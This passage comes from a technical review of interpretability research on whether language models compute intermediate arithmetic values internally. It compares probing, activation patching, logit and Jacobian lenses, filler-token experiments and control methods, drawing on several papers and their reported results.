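We would expect 52 if later layers subtract 4 from the 56. But a state that supplies only the 31 also gives 52, because both prompts contain 25. Changing the 25 in the source prompt to 27 removes this overlap. The source's intermediate value is then 58, and the answer should be 54 if the state supplies the 58, 52 if it supplies only the 31, and 40 if it supplies only the 27. A state that contains 31 and 27 but not their sum would still give 54, a problem we address in the next section.

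The position of the patch limits the possible outcomes. At the closing bracket, the state can't reflect the 9, which comes later in the prompt, so a patch there can produce 52 but not 47. At the equals sign, both are possible. As with single sums, though, 47 doesn't necessarily mean the model had finished the calculation, since the copied state may contain the 56 and the 9 separately.

The experimenter also has to record all of these answers, whereas Stolfo and colleagues compared only the source and target answers in their maps for three operands.

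### Sub-answers before and during a chain of thought

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) studied whether models solve a problem before or while they write out their reasoning. The problems are short lists of equations, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", in which the model needs the intermediate value B = 5 to get A = 6. Three solved examples in each prompt showed the model how to copy out the equations and solve them in order, ending with "B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6".

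The problems came in five levels of difficulty, with 10,000 problems per level for training probes and 2,000 for testing them. For every variable, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer and token position, in both the prompt and the written reasoning, to predict the variable's final value, a digit from 0 to 9. They then found the first position at which the probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate:

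$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \mid \max_l \text{acc}(t, l, v) > 0.9\,\}$$

Positions count from the start of the written reasoning, so a negative $t^*$ means that a probe could read the variable in the prompt. The experiments covered nine models from the Qwen2.5, Yi 1.5, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Nearly all solved almost every problem.

In the 2024 version of the paper, before the written reasoning began, probes could read any variable that took at most one operation to compute. A later version reports much lower accuracies for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the best accuracy at any position in the prompt.

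| Problem | Variable | Operations needed | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2; A=? | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | A | 1 | 100% | 49.2% |
| | B | 2 | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | B | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| | A | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | C | 1 | 99.8% | 50.6% |
| | B | 2 | 49.0% | 22.6% |
| | A | 3 | 25.1% | 18.1% |

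In a 2024 version of their paper, Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve simple sub-problems before the chain of thought begins and harder ones while writing it. In a later version, they concluded that models tend to form even the simple sub-answers while writing. The later results were similar for thresholds from 85% to 95%, so a different threshold doesn't explain the change.

The later accuracies for simple sub-answers are still above guessing. On "A=1+B, B=2+3", the probes for A had the same accuracy, 17.8%, in five of the nine models, presumably because they always guessed the most common value. For B, accuracy ranged from 29% in Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67% in Qwen2.5-32B. At a 50% threshold, all four Qwen models would count as having B before they start writing. Some of this accuracy could come from the probes adding the two digits themselves. The next section discusses this possibility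 and a re-test of the experiment.

The patching experiments also changed between versions. In 2024, the researchers chose the states of Qwen2.5-7B from which probes could read B well and replaced them with states from a problem with a different B. This always changed the final answer, while replacing states from which probes read B poorly never did.

However, the model wrote its own reasoning after the patch. It may have copied a new digit from the patched states, written "B=2+4" and worked out the rest from there, without already having a sub-answer. A second test is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers patched the same states in the prompt but forced the written reasoning to keep the original "B=2+3", the final answer always followed the written reasoning.

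For the later version, they divided the states into a coarse grid, with one cell for each equation and each group of four layers, and patched one cell at a time. They fixed the text up to a chosen token and let the model generate only that token, which was the value in "B=5", the 5 in "A=1+5" or the final answer. A patch succeeded if the model generated the correct token for the source problem.

Patches to the "B=2+3" just before "B=5" in the written reasoning changed the value in "B=5", but patches to the same equation in the prompt had almost no effect. Only patches to the written "B=5" had a strong effect on the 5 in "A=1+5". Kudo and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the written 5 rather than adding 2 and 3 again. Most of the other Qwen models gave similar results, but the prompt had a weak influence in Qwen2.5-Math and the remaining model families.

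When the generated token is the final answer, this scoring method misses the outcome that would identify an intermediate value. In one of the researchers' examples, the source is "A=1+B, B=2+4", with the answer 7, and the target is "A=2+B, B=1+3", with the answer 6. If a patch carried over only B = 6, the model should answer 2 + 6 = 8, which doesn't count as a success. The researchers also report how often the answer stayed the same, so if the two rates add up to less than 100%, some patches had another effect, but the rates don't show which one. The tests on "B=5" don't have this problem because the intermediate value is itself the output.

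The prompt's weak influence may also be specific to this format. When "B=2+3" appears a few tokens earlier, the model can do the sum there, whether or not it already did so in the prompt. A model that has to answer directly doesn't have that written step to work from.

Kudo and colleagues tested this in an appendix, where they compared three output formats on problems like "A=1+B, B=2+3" with Qwen2.5-7B.

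| What the model writes | Correct answers | Best accuracy for B in the prompt | Best accuracy for A in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equations and their results | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Only "B=5, A=6" | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Only "A=6" | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

Both values were easier to decode from activations in the prompt when the model was not going to copy out the equations. This suggests that the model computes more during the prompt when it will generate less text before answering, so results from runs with a full chain of thought may understate how much it computes before a direct answer.

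In the direct-answer runs, no probe reached the 90% threshold at any position. Kudo and colleagues suggest that when the model fails to solve a problem, its states may not contain the sub-answers in a form a linear probe can read. The figures don't test this directly. At the answer, the probes were 80.7% accurate for A and 79.2% for B, close to the model's own 77.8%. A probe that reads the model's own result can't be right much more often than the model is, so 90% may have been out of reach even if the model computed a value for B every time. Comparing solved and unsolved problems would be more informative.

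When Llama 3.2 3B failed on a problem, the probe for B had often predicted the correct digit at an earlier step. In one case B was 4, but the model wrote 0. The researchers suspect that the model represents prompt digits and calculated digits in neighbouring regions and sometimes confuses them, but they leave this for later work.

### Chain-of-thought states in a direct answer

Researchers can also patch a hidden state from a chain of thought into a run that answers directly. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, once with written steps and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied the state at one token of the written steps into the last position of the direct run, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

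Without patching, direct answers were right 8.7% of the time in Llama and 19.8% in Qwen, compared with 84.6% and 89.2% with written steps. At least one patch led to the correct answer for over 99% of the problems, including problems that the model got wrong with written steps.

That figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. A chain of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model allows about 1,600 patches, since the researchers patched every other layer. If each patch had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, 500 attempts would solve more than 99% of problems at least once. The average success rate for a single patch in Llama was between 18% and 33%, depending on the layer. When random vectors of the same size replaced the patches that had worked, the model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time.

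The patches also seem to work mostly by making the model reason in writing. After a patch from a verb or a name, the model often wrote out its steps despite the instruction to skip them. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 42% of the time, but patches from the results of calculations succeeded only 19% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of the chain did better than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%). If the patches worked by supplying intermediate values, the results of calculations and the later parts of the chain should be the most useful. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the states contain information that solves the task, but states that only override the instruction to skip the steps could produce much of this pattern.

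### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens can't show an intermediate value that the model stores in directions the output layer ignores. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, addresses this by estimating what the later layers usually do to a state before applying the output layer.

The estimate comes from derivatives. A small change to one number in the state at layer $\ell$ changes every number in the final state a little. The matrix of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian, and the lens uses its average:

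$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one, so $J_\ell$ also reflects what the state leads the model to write further on. The average runs over 1,000 passages similar to the text used in pre-training. The scores for the vocabulary are

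$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, this is the logit lens.

The lens uses a Jacobian averaged over ordinary text, which mostly reflects what the later layers do in general, so the lens is unlikely to add the operands itself. A Jacobian taken from a single arithmetic prompt could include the calculation that those layers perform on that prompt. Like the logit lens, this lens can only show values that have their own token.

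Anthropic's researchers compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. On a set that tested the order of operations, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate step much more reliably.

They also used the lens to follow a three-step calculation in Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt was "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model correctly answered with 49. In the first third of the network, the lens showed none of the three results (21, 42 and 49) at the last position. All three then rose together in the rankings and separated about 71% of the way through the layers. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 reached the top only in the last layers. According to the paper, activation patching confirmed this order.

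The lens was applied at only 25 evenly spaced layers, so these depths are accurate only to about 4 points. Even so, the order is what we would expect if the model works from the brackets outwards. If it had multiplied out the brackets instead, to get 8 + 34 + 7, it would not have needed the 21.

If the result of the first step always appears about 71% of the way through the model, there may not be enough layers left for a fourth or fifth step, and accuracy should fall as problems get longer. If the model can use its depth more flexibly, that result should appear at an earlier layer in longer problems. Taking the same readings on problems with one to five steps and comparing the depth at which the first result reaches the top could show which is true.

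The researchers have a way to test whether a model uses what the lens reads. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for two tokens, such as "France" and "China". They calculate how much of each direction the state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. For example, in questions about a country's capital, language or continent, this swap should make the model answer for China instead of France.

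Swaps between countries put the matching answer on top in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words, in questions about relations between numbers, never did. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes across all categories from 76 to 101 of 192. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the directions that the lens reads, or may represent them in a form that doesn't align with the number tokens. Either way, a number at the top of the lens's list may not be in the form that the rest of the model uses.

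In another experiment, the model did rely on the numbers in the lens, but only for some tasks. The researchers used passages with line breaks at a fixed width, so the model needed something like a running total of the characters in a line. When they asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Swapping values in the forties for values in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number instead, the same swap changed the answer from F to S.

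But when the model only had to continue the passage, no number tokens appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect. The model still broke the line in about the right place. The results were similar across eleven passages. The model can evidently keep a running total in a form that the lens doesn't show, so the lens showing no intermediate value in an arithmetic problem is weak evidence that the value is missing.

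### Filler tokens before the answer

When a model answers directly, it can combine all the inputs only at the last few positions of the prompt. Content-free tokens between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots, give it more positions but no more layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested whether the extra positions improve accuracy in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined how the models use them. Redwood Research had earlier measured such gains in commercial models, which a later section covers.

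The first of four tasks was to add a number to a numerical fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The second was to add two such facts, for example the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The third was to give a letter in a name that the model first had to identify. The fourth used a system of equations with random numbers and made-up variable names, for example ab = 51 and da = 2ab - 21, followed by the question "what is 3da-79?" Starting from 51, the steps give 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

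| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a number | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Two facts added | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| A letter in a name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped by similar amounts, but scrambled versions of the sequences did about 10 points worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is unsurprising because those positions can't contain information about the question.

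Counting filler changed about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers on two facts from wrong to right. The net gain was small, so the filler must also have changed a good number from right to wrong. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, can produce the filler itself. When the researchers told it not to reason in words, it complied in 71% of attempts. On those problems, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting, although the text it wrote contained no trace of the calculation.

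Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, kept only number tokens, and measured how often the top-ranked number exactly matched a value in the calculation. In DeepSeek V3, with two facts and ten dots, the first operand was most readable at the first few dots and the second operand at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. With a Jacobian lens fitted to the same model, readability of all three values peaked at the same layers and positions.

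Without filler, the sum was still clearly readable at the answer position, but the operands were faint and not well separated. Filler therefore seems to let the model retrieve the two facts at different positions.

When the model got the answer wrong, both operands were still readable in the filler but the correct sum was not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The readable operands are good evidence that retrieval was not the main difficulty. The missing sum is weaker evidence that addition failed, because the last layers just before the answer mostly reflect what the model is about to write. If that is a wrong number, the correct sum is unlikely to rank first there, whatever went wrong earlier.

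The system of equations is a better test of calculation because its variable names and numbers are random, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the whole problem in training. It may still recall single steps such as 2 × 51. The intermediate values appeared in the order of the calculation, from earlier to later layers. This was true both without filler, when all the values appeared at the answer position, and with 25 filler dots, when they were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

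With the extra positions, accuracy on the equations roughly doubled in both models. The size of this gain is surprising because the steps have to follow one another, so extra positions should help less than they would with two facts that the model can look up separately. They may let the model repeat or refine a step that is unreliable at a single position, but the readings don't show whether this happens.

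The researchers also tried to find these values without knowing them in advance. For each problem, they subtracted each token's average logit-lens score over all problems, then added up the results across layers and filler positions. For the equations, the middle value (81 in the example) was among the top two number tokens in 82.1% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved. For the two-fact problems, both operands were the top two in only 35.2%. When the researchers gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, it named both operands in 82.3% of cases, but this fell to 36.4% without the word tokens. The other model evidently used words such as element names to pick out the right numbers.

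### Transplanting the filler

When a model processes a token, it stores the key and value vectors from each layer so that later positions can attend to them. To test whether the answer depends on the filler, Brauer and colleagues replaced these vectors at the filler positions with those from a donor problem and left the target problem's question unchanged.

The experiment started with 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts. With 100 filler dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, or 22% when it had originally solved the donor problem but not the target. The rate was probably modest partly because the target's question was still in the prompt. Without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler,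 it dropped to 3% or 4% at that layer, so the model could still get some information directly from the question.

Pairs of prompts that add the same number can't show whether the filler supplied the fact or the finished sum. Suppose the target prompt adds 93 to Mozart's age at death (35) and the donor prompt adds 93 to Beethoven's (56). Transplanting either Beethoven's age or the donor's sum should make the model answer 149. If the target instead added 20 to Mozart's age, the answer would be 55 if the transplant had no effect, 76 if it supplied only Beethoven's age, and 149 if it supplied the donor's sum.

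A test with two facts gives some evidence that the filler supplies the operands. In 405 pairs that differed in only one operand, transplanting all the filler raised the donor's answer by 70 places, from rank 88 to 18. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens could read that operand in at least 15% of problems still raised it by 65 places. Transplanting the other 41 positions moved it by only 12 and never produced the donor's answer. For the other operand, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. The lens found the operands earlier in the filler and the sum just before the answer, so the transplants probably carried the operands rather than the sum.

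The equation experiment used 409 pairs of problems with the same last step but different middle values. After the transplant, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to 15. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases but matched the donor's in only 6.4%, so most of the changes produced some other number. Even a match would not show at which step the transplant took effect. For example, if the question in both problems is "what is 3da-79?", transplanting the donor's 81, 243 or 164 would lead to an answer of 164.

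## Telling a computed value from a copy of the inputs

A linear probe that reads 42 from a state may have added the stored operands, 17 and 25, itself. It can do this addition exactly. Suppose that the state holds the operands $a$ and $b$ as plain quantities along two directions. The probe can then give each label $k$ the score

$$\text{score}_k = k\,(a + b) - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

For any one label, this score is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant, so a linear classifier can compute it. The score is highest when $k = a + b$. For 17 and 25, label 42 scores 882, while 41 and 43 both score 881.5. The margin is small, but the probe still picks 42 as long as noise shifts the stored total by less than 0.5.

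### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can have enough weights to learn to add the inputs itself. A linear probe from the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B to 1,000 possible answers has about 4.1 million weights, and researchers often train such probes on fewer than 10,000 prompts. Naganna and colleagues used 7,500 problems, which would give this probe about 550 weights per problem. Testing on new problems exposes a probe that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned to add, because a probe that can add will also solve new problems.

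In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

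| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real task, although the large neural network can memorise far more than the others.

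Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gives the probe an advantage because the word itself is easier to recognise there. Accuracy curves across layers, like those used to find onset layers in earlier sections, may also partly reflect how easy the operands are to read.

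Other researchers have questioned the control tasks themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe reached 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other results pointed the other way. The paper's explanation is that the representation may contribute to control accuracy even when the labels are random. Instead of subtracting control accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels. The count is lower when the representation makes the labels easy to predict.

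For sums, control tasks have a more basic limitation. If we give every pair of operands a random label, no probe can predict the label of a new pair, so any probe that predicts sums well will look selective, even if it adds the operands itself. If we instead give every first operand a random label, we measure how easily the probe can identify that operand, which is the same whether or not the state also holds the sum. For arithmetic, high selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the representation encodes the target property than Barez and colleagues suggest.

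A control has to target the shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, predict whether a state from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer when copied into a direct-answer run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes tested at the main layers still beat it. A probe for sums needs a control for information about the operands.

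One easy check is to train the same probe at an early layer where the operands are already readable. If the probe itself can add them, it should also succeed there. Such a control makes it less likely that Sun and colleagues' probes for the correct digit in Gemma 2 2B did the addition themselves. Later layers may still hold the operands in a form that is easier to add, so the control isn't conclusive.

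Conditional probing controls for the operands directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline $B$ together with the state $h$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the state:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The difference shows what the state adds to the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the state's score can mislead. Suppose a state holds only the parts of speech that the word itself leaves open. Because most words aren't ambiguous, the state would score lower than the word alone, and the subtraction would give a negative result even though the state adds information. In the language model RoBERTa, the conditional version showed that only the part-of-speech information already available from the word faded in later layers, while simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information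 faded in general.

For a sum, the baseline would be the operands. A positive difference then shows that the state contains more than separate copies of the operands, but the extra information might not be the sum, and the model might not use it.

### A copied digit that probes miss

Shalev Merin (2026) builds a series of tests on this idea in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*. The paper is a November preprint by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. Shalev Merin fixed the decision rules for most of the experiments in advance and lists the analyses that came later.

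The first experiments show that a probe can miss even a digit copied from the question. Shalev Merin took 77 school-level word problems and made sets of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten states at the last prompt token must come from that digit. The minimal-pair probe reads these states after subtracting the average of the ten:

$$h_{q,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{q,d'}$$

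Here $h_{q,d}$ is the state for question $q$ with digit $d$. The subtraction removes what the ten prompts have in common. An ordinary probe uses only $h_{q,d}$. Both probes were tested on a kind of question that did not appear in training, where guessing gives about 0.10. Qwen2.5 is a standard transformer, while Ouro is a looped model that runs the same layers up to four times.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe, same questions | Best ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | Best ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions |
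|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. At the other layers tested, the ordinary probe reached at most 0.29. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a value is absent.

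Changing a digit barely changes the state, which is the main difficulty. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. The minimal-pair probe avoids this difficulty by comparing several versions of the same question. It can therefore show that the digit is present, but it can't read the digit from a single new prompt.

The same probe could also decode a number in an added, irrelevant sentence (0.96–1.00 in Ouro-1.4B) and a colour word in that sentence (0.99–1.00). Every token that Shalev Merin varied could be decoded at the last prompt token, whether or not it was needed to solve the problem.

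Most of the studies in earlier sections used bare expressions rather than word problems. In prompts such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe scored 0.96 to 1.00 on the last digits of both operands. A failed probe is therefore better evidence that a value is absent in bare sums than in word problems, but a successful probe for the sum is harder to interpret because the operands are so easy to read.

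### Beyond copies

To test for a computed value, Shalev Merin varies the operands together and first checks whether the state holds more than separate copies of them. The comparison uses one-hot codes, which have one entry per digit, set to 1 if that digit is present and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on the codes for digits $a$ and $b$ can give label $k$ any score of the form $f_k(a) + g_k(b)$.

Take operands from 0 to 2. If the label is the ordinary sum, from 0 to 4, the score at the start of this section has the required form, so the copies are enough for perfect accuracy. Now let the label be the remainder when the sum is divided by 3:

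| | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $a = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $a = 2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every remainder appears once in each row and once in each column. The sum of the correct label's scores over the nine problems therefore includes every $f_k(a)$ and every $g_k(b)$ exactly once. So does the sum for the next label along (1 instead of 0, 2 instead of 1, 0 instead of 2). The two sums are equal, so the correct label can't have the higher score in all nine problems. A probe trained equally on all nine can do no better than give each remainder a probability of one third.

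Success on the remainder therefore requires something in the state that depends on both operands together. Shalev Merin trains the same probe on the one-hot codes, calls its accuracy the copy ceiling, and counts only the state's accuracy above that ceiling. For bare additions in Ouro-1.4B, the probe read the last digit of the sum from the state with 0.71 accuracy before the model began its answer, compared with a copy ceiling of 0.10.

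Most of the later tests use remainders after division by 5. If they used division by 10, a probe for the last digit of $a + b$ would pick up information about the last digit of $a - b$, and vice versa, because the two digits are always both even or both odd.

A probe score above the ceiling doesn't show that the model has added the operands. In a second set of bare additions, the probe for $a + b$ exceeded its ceiling by 0.37, but the probe for $a - b$, which the problems didn't require, exceeded its own by 0.46. The state evidently mixed the operands in a way that let probes read several combinations of them.

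Such mixtures may arise without serving any purpose. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the simplest case. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true, so it equals their sum modulo 2. Linear probes could read the XOR of pairs of features that a model had no obvious reason to combine. One commenter suggested that the model represents each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for instance because attention heads have to divide their weight between them. The effect may be weaker than it first appeared. In another commenter's test, probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe can reach just by checking whether either feature is true.

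### Following the operation

The second test compares problems that differ only in the operation, because a computed value should change when the operation does. In one version, Maya's friend "gave her B more stickers", and in the other the friend "took B of her stickers". A state that holds the intermediate value should favour $a + b$ in the first and $a - b$ in the second, whereas a generic mixture of the inputs should favour the same combination in both.

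Shalev Merin first removes everything that separate copies of the operands can explain. For each label, the test then groups the states by the label's value and measures what share of the remaining variance the group averages account for. Let $S_+$ be the share for $a + b$ and $S_-$ the share for $a - b$. Then

$$D_{\text{plus}} = S_+ - S_- \quad \text{on addition problems}, \qquad D_{\text{minus}} = S_- - S_+ \quad \text{on subtraction problems}$$

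and $I$ is the average of the two. A constant preference for sums raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels. The state passes if both differences are positive, the confidence interval for $I$ lies above zero, and $I$ is at least 30% of $N$, the average share of the combination that each problem needs.

An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies instead of shares. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write an intermediate value in a chain of thought, this version wrongly did not count the value as computed, although the model wrote the right one in 91% of cases. The test failed because the state encoded each pair of operands so distinctly that probes could read even random functions of the pair with 99% to 100% accuracy. The accuracies for $a + b$ and $a - b$ were both near the maximum, so they could differ only slightly.

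Shalev Merin replaced accuracies with shares and settled on the new rule before trying it on new cases. The rule passed just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answer to a second step, and just before Mistral 7B wrote an intermediate value. Merin used Mistral as a substitute because one smaller Qwen model had reached 78% accuracy instead of the required 80%, and another had failed a pilot. Only three tokens before either model wrote the value, the result was unclear, so an unclear result doesn't show that a value is absent.

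### Beyond generic mixing

The 30% threshold comes from synthetic states that contain no computed sum or difference. Each holds copies of the inputs and one arbitrary mixture of them, such as the output of a random neural network or a random code for each pair of operands. Among 420 sets of these states, the largest ratio of $I$ to $N$ was 0.19. Shalev Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to 30%. None of 420 new sets reached the threshold.

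The threshold matters because mixing alone gave values of $I$ up to 0.14 on the earlier accuracy-based test, close to the 0.157 measured in Ouro-1.4B. But the threshold is based on only five kinds of mixture, and it may be unreliable if a real model combines its inputs in other ways.

### Use

The last test checks whether the model uses the value. A successful patch of the whole state isn't enough, because the state may hold only the separate operands. Shalev Merin therefore replaces only part of the state:

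$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

Here $h'$ is the state from the source prompt, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the candidate value varies. The researcher first removes any component these directions share with those of the copied operands, then compares the patch with one in random directions. The value counts as used if the patch changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than the random patch, and the confidence interval for the difference is above zero.

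Removing copies of the inputs can eliminate most of a patching effect. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, patching the intermediate value's directions changed the value the model later wrote in 30% of pairs. Patching only the part of those directions not shared with the copies changed it in 2%.

Shalev Merin used a task without arithmetic to check that the test can detect a value the model never writes. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires identifying the country but not writing it. Across 1,038 cities, patching the country's directions at the city's last token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, while patching the whole state did so in 85%.

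The country could be decoded at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward. But patching there never changed the answer, and even replacing the whole state had no effect through layer 20, so the model doesn't use the country value at that position.

Shalev Merin also trained five six-layer transformers on a task in which they had to add or subtract two numbers, convert the result with a fixed table, and add a third number that came several tokens later. All arithmetic was modulo 23. A separate method had already shown that the models held the first result at the semicolon after the first two numbers. The patch confirmed that all five models used it there. The test found no such use in five comparison models trained on a task that didn't need this result.

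The test for following the operation was less specific. In the first five models it gave a positive result at every position tested, including filler tokens where the first result was readable but unused. It also gave one false positive in 270 new sets of synthetic states. A positive result is therefore evidence that the value is present, but only the patch tests whether the model uses it.

### An intermediate value in Ouro

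Shalev Merin applied these tests to Ouro-1.4B on problems of the form $a + b - c$ or $a - b - c$. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, so the intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. The state came from the position of the 4, where the model predicts the 7. The average shares of the remaining variance were:

| | Share for $a + b$ | Share for $a - b$ | Needed minus other |
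|---|---|---|---|
| Addition problems | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Subtraction problems | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

This gives $I = 0.0045$ and $N = 0.007$, a ratio of 0.64 (0.63 with unrounded figures), well above the threshold. After Shalev Merin allowed for the carry and borrow, the ratio was still 0.57, above the threshold of 0.25 for this design. So the state reflects the operation, though the effect makes up less than 1% of the remaining variance.

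In a problem of the form $a + b - c$, the sum $a + b$ also equals the answer plus $c$. If the sum is 60 and $c$ is 13, the model may have computed 60 and subtracted 13, or it may have computed 47 in some other way and left a trace of 47 + 13 in the state. No probe label can separate these explanations, because $a + b$ and the answer plus $c$ are always the same number.

The patches didn't establish whether the model computes the intermediate value or only carries a copy of the inputs. Replacing the intermediate value's directions after each of the first three loops changed the written digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. Shalev Merin found no clear running total at the end of the sentence that gives $b$, before the model has read $c$.

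### Sub-answers before a direct answer

The most direct test of intermediate values in a standard model revisits the equation problems from the previous section. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, the later version of their study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) conclude that models compute sub-answers only while writing out their reasoning. They excluded equations such as 2+3 from the test set if they appeared in the training set. This prevents a probe from memorising sub-answers, but the probe could still calculate them from the inputs.

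Shalev Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher accuracies. In problems such as "A=2+B, B=3+2", the ordinary probe predicted B with up to 0.64 accuracy before the chain of thought. When the model answered directly, the probe's accuracy for B reached 0.58 at the last prompt token and 0.74 just before the answer. Always guessing the most common value would give an accuracy of about 0.20 at the last prompt token.

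These figures do not reliably show what the model holds. In the prompts with a chain of thought, the same probe decoded the first operand in B's equation with an accuracy of only 0.59 at the last prompt token, although the minimal pairs gave 1.00. Kudo and colleagues' 90% threshold would therefore have missed a number that was certainly present.

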